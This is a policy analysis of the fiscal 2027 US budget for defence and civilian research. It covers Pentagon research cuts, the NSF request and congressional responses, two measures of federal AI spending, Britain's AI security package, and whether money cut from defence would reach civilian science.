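The exhibit shows that the Pentagon's basic research budget would fall by about $0.2 billion from the 2026 annual bill, or 9 per cent, and applied research by $1.1 billion, or 15 per cent. Including the one-time money for 2026 raises the cuts to 11 and 23 per cent. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* instead reported that basic research would fall by $3.7 billion, which is more than the Pentagon's entire basic research budget in 2025 or 2026.

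The figures may differ partly because Defense One used documents that the administration released on 3 April, before the Pentagon published the programme-by-programme figures on 21 April. The early documents may also have included other work under basic research, since Defense One attributed $2.6 billion of the cut to the Space Force, but the whole department had only $2.4 billion for basic research in 2026. Neither publication explains the gap, so the exhibit's figures are safer to use.

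Defense One also suggested that private companies might partly offset the cuts, because technology firms that sell to both military and civilian customers spend more of their own money on research than traditional contractors do. This is plausible for drones and software but much less so for basic research, since rivals can use the results and a firm may wait decades for a product. The article's example is Ukraine, where more than a thousand defence start-ups are said to have grown with very limited government help. But it also reports that the Ukrainian government allocated about $20 billion to military research and development in 2026.

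### The National Science Foundation

The administration asked for $3.96 billion for the National Science Foundation, 55 per cent less than the $8.75 billion that Congress provided for 2026. These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The request would concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum science and the administration's Genesis Mission, and close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences.

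The cut to the foundation's budget would save $4.8 billion, about 1.4 per cent of the Pentagon's research request. The proposed increase in the Pentagon's RDTE account is 28 times as large, so the cut would pay for very little of it. The administration could have left the foundation's budget uncut and still requested $128 billion more for the RDTE account.

If the elasticity for defence research is 0.01, the earlier estimates of economic returns imply that moving a dollar from civilian to defence research is worthwhile only if it produces about $5 in security benefits. Had the whole $4.8 billion gone to the Pentagon, it would have needed to produce about $24 billion in security benefits. These rough figures use average returns, which could differ from those on the last dollar of either budget.

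### What Congress had done by early December

Congress sets defence policy and approves spending amounts in an authorisation act, and provides the money in a separate appropriations act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the House passed its authorisation bill on 22 July, and its appropriations committee approved a defence spending bill on 26 June. Neither bill had become law by September.

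On 1 September the House cleared a stopgap funding bill to keep the government running until 11 December, after the midterm elections (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Draft science bills released by the Senate Appropriations Committee on 12 November would slightly increase funding for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programmes. House appropriators had backed cuts of 20 and 17 per cent respectively (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

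| National Science Foundation, fiscal 2027 | $ billion | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | 3.96 | −55% |
| House committee | 7.00 | −20% |
| Senate committee draft | 8.83 | +1% |

The Senate's report would also reject the closure of the social science directorate and require the foundation to announce its funding competitions on time. These instructions matter because members of Congress have complained that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend their money.

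The Senate committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for defence, almost exactly what the president had requested in annual funding, but objected to how he had divided the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money makes it harder for companies to plan their own research and factories. It also notes that stopgap laws do not extend such money, and that the government had committed only half of the 2025 law's funds almost a year after Congress passed it.

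The committee therefore moved nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into the annual bill, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Much of this was for purchases, including about $41 billion for long-term missile contracts, so the change would preserve only part of the $124.9 billion in one-time research money. Without a separate law, the RDTE account would be far below $343.7 billion.

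The committee's objection is even stronger for research than for missiles. A factory can deliver a fixed number of missiles and stop, but a laboratory that hires a team with one year's money must find more the next year or dismiss people who have just learned the work. The administration seems to have avoided this problem for basic and applied research, since it asked for no one-time money for either, but it also cut both.

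Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal. President Trump was still asking for $1.5 trillion for defence, while officials were discussing a smaller increase to replace used munitions.

### Two measures of federal AI money

One count suggests that civilian agencies lead in federal AI work, and another suggests that the Pentagon does almost all of it. Both can be right because they measure different things.

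The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's annual account of computing research, puts the request for AI research in fiscal 2026 at $2.8 billion. The total consists of $1,834 million for projects mainly about AI and $989 million for the AI part of other computing projects. The next table combines the two amounts for each agency.

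| AI research, $ million | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,265 | 748 | −41% | 26.5% |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | 855 | 636 | −26% | 22.5% |
| National Science Foundation | 890 | 517 | −42% | 18.3% |
| Energy Department, apart from nuclear weapons | 560 | 449 | −20% | 15.9% |
| Nuclear weapons agency | 86 | 82 | −4% | 2.9% |
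| All others | 536 | 391 | −27% | 13.8% |
| Total | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% | 100% |

Defence would have provided less than a quarter of the money. But the ranking depends on the second part of the count, in which agencies judge how much of a broader project is about AI. More than three-quarters of the health institutes' total comes from that part. Among projects mainly about AI, the Defense Department comes first with 32 per cent, and the health institutes' share falls to 9 per cent.

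The $2.8 billion is also a request, although the White House published it in May 2026, after Congress had passed the annual bills for that year. Congress had by then rejected most of the proposed civilian cuts, so actual AI research spending was probably higher and the civilian share larger. But the figure leaves out some defence work that AI depends on. For example, it excludes the $1.0 billion that DARPA requested for electronics research, about four times its request for AI.

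*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, Brookings Institution, 2026) identifies 1,743 federal contracts awarded between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The Pentagon held 1,319 of them. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion in total, with the Pentagon's accounting for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 per cent. The Pentagon's share was 76 per cent in the group's 2022 count.

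Potential value is the most the government could spend if it used every option and placed every order a contract allows. It had so far committed $7.2 billion, about 8 per cent of that maximum. This averages about $2.9 billion a year over two and a half years, close to the AI research request. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and the government may never place many of those orders.

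The search covered contracts, which are mostly purchases of products and services, but not grants, through which civilian agencies pay for much of their research. The health department's AI contracts had a potential value of $138 million over the whole period, less than a fifth of the amount requested for AI research at the National Institutes of Health in a single year. Because the search used two terms, it will miss contracts that describe the same technology as "machine learning", and it may include large contracts in which AI is a small part.

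The 98.9 per cent figure therefore suggests that the Pentagon is by far the government's largest potential customer for AI products, but it is poor evidence that the Pentagon dominates AI research. Its demand could still influence research, because companies tend to develop what large customers want.

A supplier with many other customers can also set conditions on use. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which, according to Denford and colleagues, effectively ended its work for the whole federal government. Civilian agencies with no part in the dispute therefore stood to lose a supplier. In such a dispute, the Pentagon can argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a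 product within the law, while the company can argue that it knows where its product is unreliable and need not sell it for every purpose. A contractor that sells only weapons could hardly have refused, so buying from civilian markets gives the military better technology but less control over its suppliers.

Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the administration pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to increase the use of AI in government-backed science. The administration's most senior science official said the same day that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. A biologist who uses AI to study proteins may produce much civilian benefit without doing any AI research, so adding this pledge to the $2.8 billion would mix two kinds of spending.

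### Britain's AI package

Britain's AI package of October 2026 covered a biosecurity laboratory, cyber defence, the AI Security Institute and a Sovereign AI Fund. The first three are security spending that can protect civilians directly, with no need to adapt a military product for civilian use.

A laboratory that identifies dangerous microbes quickly is useful whether an outbreak starts with an attack, an accident or an infected animal. Software fixes that keep a hostile state out of a hospital's computers also keep out criminals. The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a developer fixes a weakness the institute finds, everyone who might have been harmed benefits, including people who never use the model.

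The security value of spending on outbreak detection and cybersecurity is easier to estimate than that of most weapons research, because hospitals face infections and criminal hackers all the time. An evaluator can measure how quickly a laboratory identified an outbreak or how many days of treatment a hospital lost to cyberattacks. Missile defence also protects civilians, but mainly against an attack that may never come. An evaluator would have to avoid double-counting a prevented outbreak as both a security and a public-health benefit.

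These examples make a stronger case for spending on security than for spending through a defence ministry. The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science department, and a health ministry could run a biosecurity laboratory. A defence or intelligence agency has an advantage where the work depends on secret information about attackers, but that secrecy can delay warnings to the hospitals and companies that need them.

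The Sovereign AI Fund has a more commercial aim. It has invested jointly with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, the British counterpart of In-Q-Tel. The security fund can tell a company what government users need and perhaps introduce the company to them. But when two public funds back the same company, the second investment is not evidence of private demand, and each fund could claim credit for the same success.

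### Whether money taken from defence would reach civilian research

Some people who accept that civilian research has higher economic returns still oppose cutting defence research, because they think only defence wins votes. They expect that a dollar cut from the Pentagon would go to lower taxes or a smaller deficit rather than to civilian research.

Past American budgets count against the first half of that argument. When governments cut spending to reduce the deficit, the research cuts fell mainly on defence. Defence research is evidently not safe from cuts, and civilian research has had enough support to escape the worst of them. But the same budgets partly support the second half, because the savings were meant to reduce borrowing and did not go to civilian laboratories.

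In the 2026 debate, civilian science seems to have enough votes in Congress to prevent deep cuts but not enough to win large increases. A Republican-led Senate committee rejected all of a Republican president's proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, and the House committee rejected more than half of it. The Senate draft would give the foundation 1 per cent more for 2027, which is probably less than inflation. Joel Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, finds that the agency lost standing with the White House over twenty years but that the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". He has spent much of his career arguing for the agency, though he also criticises its supporters. He describes funding over those twenty years as flat.

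The way Congress divides spending among bills is another obstacle. The foundation's money comes from a bill that also funds NASA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts that bill at $81.1 billion, with $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI. A senator who wants more for the foundation has to take it from other agencies in the bill, such as NASA or the FBI. To take it from a missile programme, congressional leaders would have to lower the total for the defence bill and raise the total for this one. Separate spending ceilings prevented such transfers for a time in the early 1990s.

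A transfer is therefore possible but not automatic. Anyone who proposes cutting a defence programme to fund civilian research should say which agency would get the money and, ideally, propose both changes in the same law. Even after a transfer becomes law, the administration could delay or withhold the civilian money, so the spending rules in the Senate's draft could matter as much as its totals.

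The political argument is also weaker for new money than for existing money. A defence programme that already has laboratories, employees and supporters in Congress is hard to convert, but the Pentagon has not yet received the $133 billion increase. Congress can still decide how much of it to provide and whether to spend any of the rest on civilian research.
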